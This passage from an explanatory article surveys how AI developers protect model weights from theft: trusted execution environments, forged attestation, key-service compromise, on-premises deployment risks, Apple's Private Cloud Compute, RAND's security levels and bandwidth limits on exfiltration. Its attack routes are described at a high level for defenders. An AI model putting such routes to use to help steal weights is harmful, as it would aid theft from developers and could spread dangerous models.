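| Virtual machine on the CPU | yes, to the program inside | the CPU's TEE |
| Link from CPU to GPU | no | encryption |
| Calculation on the GPU | yes | the GPU's protected mode |

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that on Nvidia's H100 system, the program on the CPU handles the weights too, so the CPU needs its own trusted execution environment (TEE). A GPU could instead fetch the key itself, and the CPU would only relay data it couldn't read. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against governments, reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on the CPU's TEE to isolate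 memory and check code.

If an attacker can forge the CPU's attestation, as TEE.fail showed with a stolen Intel key, the procedure fails at the fourth step, and the key service sends the weights' key to an unprotected machine. The attacker doesn't need to defeat the encryption or the GPU's protected mode, which still work as designed. Intel can revoke the stolen attestation key afterwards, which prevents further key releases but doesn't recover the weights.

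A thief might not need a forgery to pass the check. If the developer forgot to remove an old version with a known flaw from the list of approved programs, the thief could run that version on a genuine chip, pass the check and then exploit the flaw. He could also attack the key service. If it runs in the developer's ordinary cloud account, anyone who takes over an administrator's login may be able to add himself to the list of those allowed to decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore discuss keeping the key service inside the TEE, although this is harder to build.

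### Whose building the chip is in

A developer with its own data centre chooses the guards, the staff and the network, so the chip mainly has to stop intruders who break in through software and employees who have a login but no reason to see the weights. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are fairly good at this.

In a rented cloud, the provider's technicians have physical access to the machines, and its administrators control the software beneath the virtual machine. The TEE protects the weights only against the administrators. The developer can keep the key service elsewhere so that the provider doesn't hold both the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them, but the developer still has to trust the provider's physical security.

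Customers such as banks and hospitals often want to run a model on their own premises to keep their data there. In 2026, Nvidia published a design for this that lets the model's developer keep "exclusive control of model weights and source code". Dell and SpaceXAI already use Blackwell chips to protect weights on customers' sites, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

"Exclusive control" is too strong, because server TEEs don't resist physical attacks. The customer guards the server but might also want to attack it. Nvidia's list of risks that its zero-trust architecture doesn't cover includes flaws in the customer's applications, but not a customer who opens the case. A hospital is unlikely to open the case, since it has a contract and a reputation to lose. This may be enough protection for an ordinary commercial model, but it would be reckless to send a model that could help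 build weapons to a building controlled by a hostile government.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests using flexHEG's sealed enclosures for such sites. The devices would encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. A foreign government could then use a model in private without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. If they can be built, the enclosures would provide the physical protection that current TEEs lack.

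### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple opened Private Cloud Compute, a confidential inference system it announced in June 2024, to unusually thorough inspection. The system handles requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other Apple devices to process themselves. Its servers use Apple's own chips, with a Secure Enclave and secure boot.

Apple records a hash of every software release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly alter. Before sending a request, the phone checks each server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple also publishes the software and tools for running it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. The published files include readable copies of iBoot and the Secure Enclave's firmware. In 2017, outsiders could read the Enclave's firmware only because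 a hacker had found the decryption key.

Apple's disclosure of its server design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the secrets are the servers' private keys and the users' data. Disclosure also makes cheating risky for Apple, because a server running unlisted software would fail the phone's check. Outsiders still can't confirm that the factory built the chips as described, so they have to trust Apple for that.

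Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a better example for protecting users than for protecting weights. Requests reach Apple through an outside relay that hides who sent them, so an attacker who had broken into one server couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it and would see only those that happened to arrive there. A model's weights are the same on every server that runs it, so an attacker trying to steal them doesn't need to reach a particular server. Developers split the largest models across many chips, but those chips usually sit close together in the same building.

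Apple's Private Cloud Compute will also become harder to inspect if it relies more on other companies' chips. Nvidia, which doesn't publish the full design of its GPUs, says they will help expand the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent review of Nvidia's protected mode, found that this mode encrypted the contents of messages between the CPU and the GPU but exposed some information about the message queues. The reviewers called the technology a major step forward but said its proprietary parts made it difficult to analyze.

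Other developers may follow Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch similar services by mid-2027. That is one person's guess, but both companies would have a reason to offer them, since the same protections could cover users' data and their model weights.

### RAND's security levels

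RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access controls and multifactor logins |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort | guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
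| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by leading state hackers | confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | the top priorities of the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said SL5 wasn't yet possible.

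Nearly everyone agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Companies now sell it, but their products don't necessarily meet RAND's requirement for SL4. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, RAND wanted trusted execution environments that resist physical attacks, and even the best one on the market may not.

RAND also complained that developers' safety policies tied security to a model's capabilities without specifying what that security would be. Some developers have since become more specific. Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But it didn't claim these measures would withstand sophisticated insiders or governments that targeted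 it specifically. The measures also depend mostly on staff and networks, and outsiders can't check them as they can check Apple's software.

### Guards, staff and bandwidth

In a draft published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into requirements that companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The requirements are meant for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and a government's spying infrastructure.

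The draft requires the chip to prove its identity, keep its keys from the host computer, encrypt everything it sends to other chips and run only signed code. The chip must also resist tampering around the keys and around the cores and memory where the weights are in plaintext. No commercial AI chip does all this, and the draft warns that chipmakers need years to add such features. Even if the chip runs only signed code, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

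Most of the other protections would work with any chip. Guards and double-doored entrances keep strangers out, and shielded racks block radio emissions. Staff are vetted and work in pairs near the weights, though according to the paper the vetting may be too weak without government help. The network has no outside connections.

A limit on outgoing data is probably the most useful protection that doesn't depend on the chip, because weights are so large. A thief with an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If hardware at the network's boundary let out only 100 kilobytes a second, the thief would need about 230 days, even with control of every computer inside and nobody noticing.

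The limit works less well for a popular public service. A limit of a million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes of text a second, would let a thief extract the weights in six days if he could replace every answer with stolen data, or in 19 months if he could hide the data in only 1% of the output. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were worthwhile. Thiergart and colleagues assume the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, which suits their main example, a company using AI for its own research.

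A developer could lose its lead even if its model weights were perfectly protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods developers use to improve their models, which an employee can reveal in a short conversation. No TEE or bandwidth limit would stop a rival from learning those methods, though the rival would still have to pay for the chips and the training.
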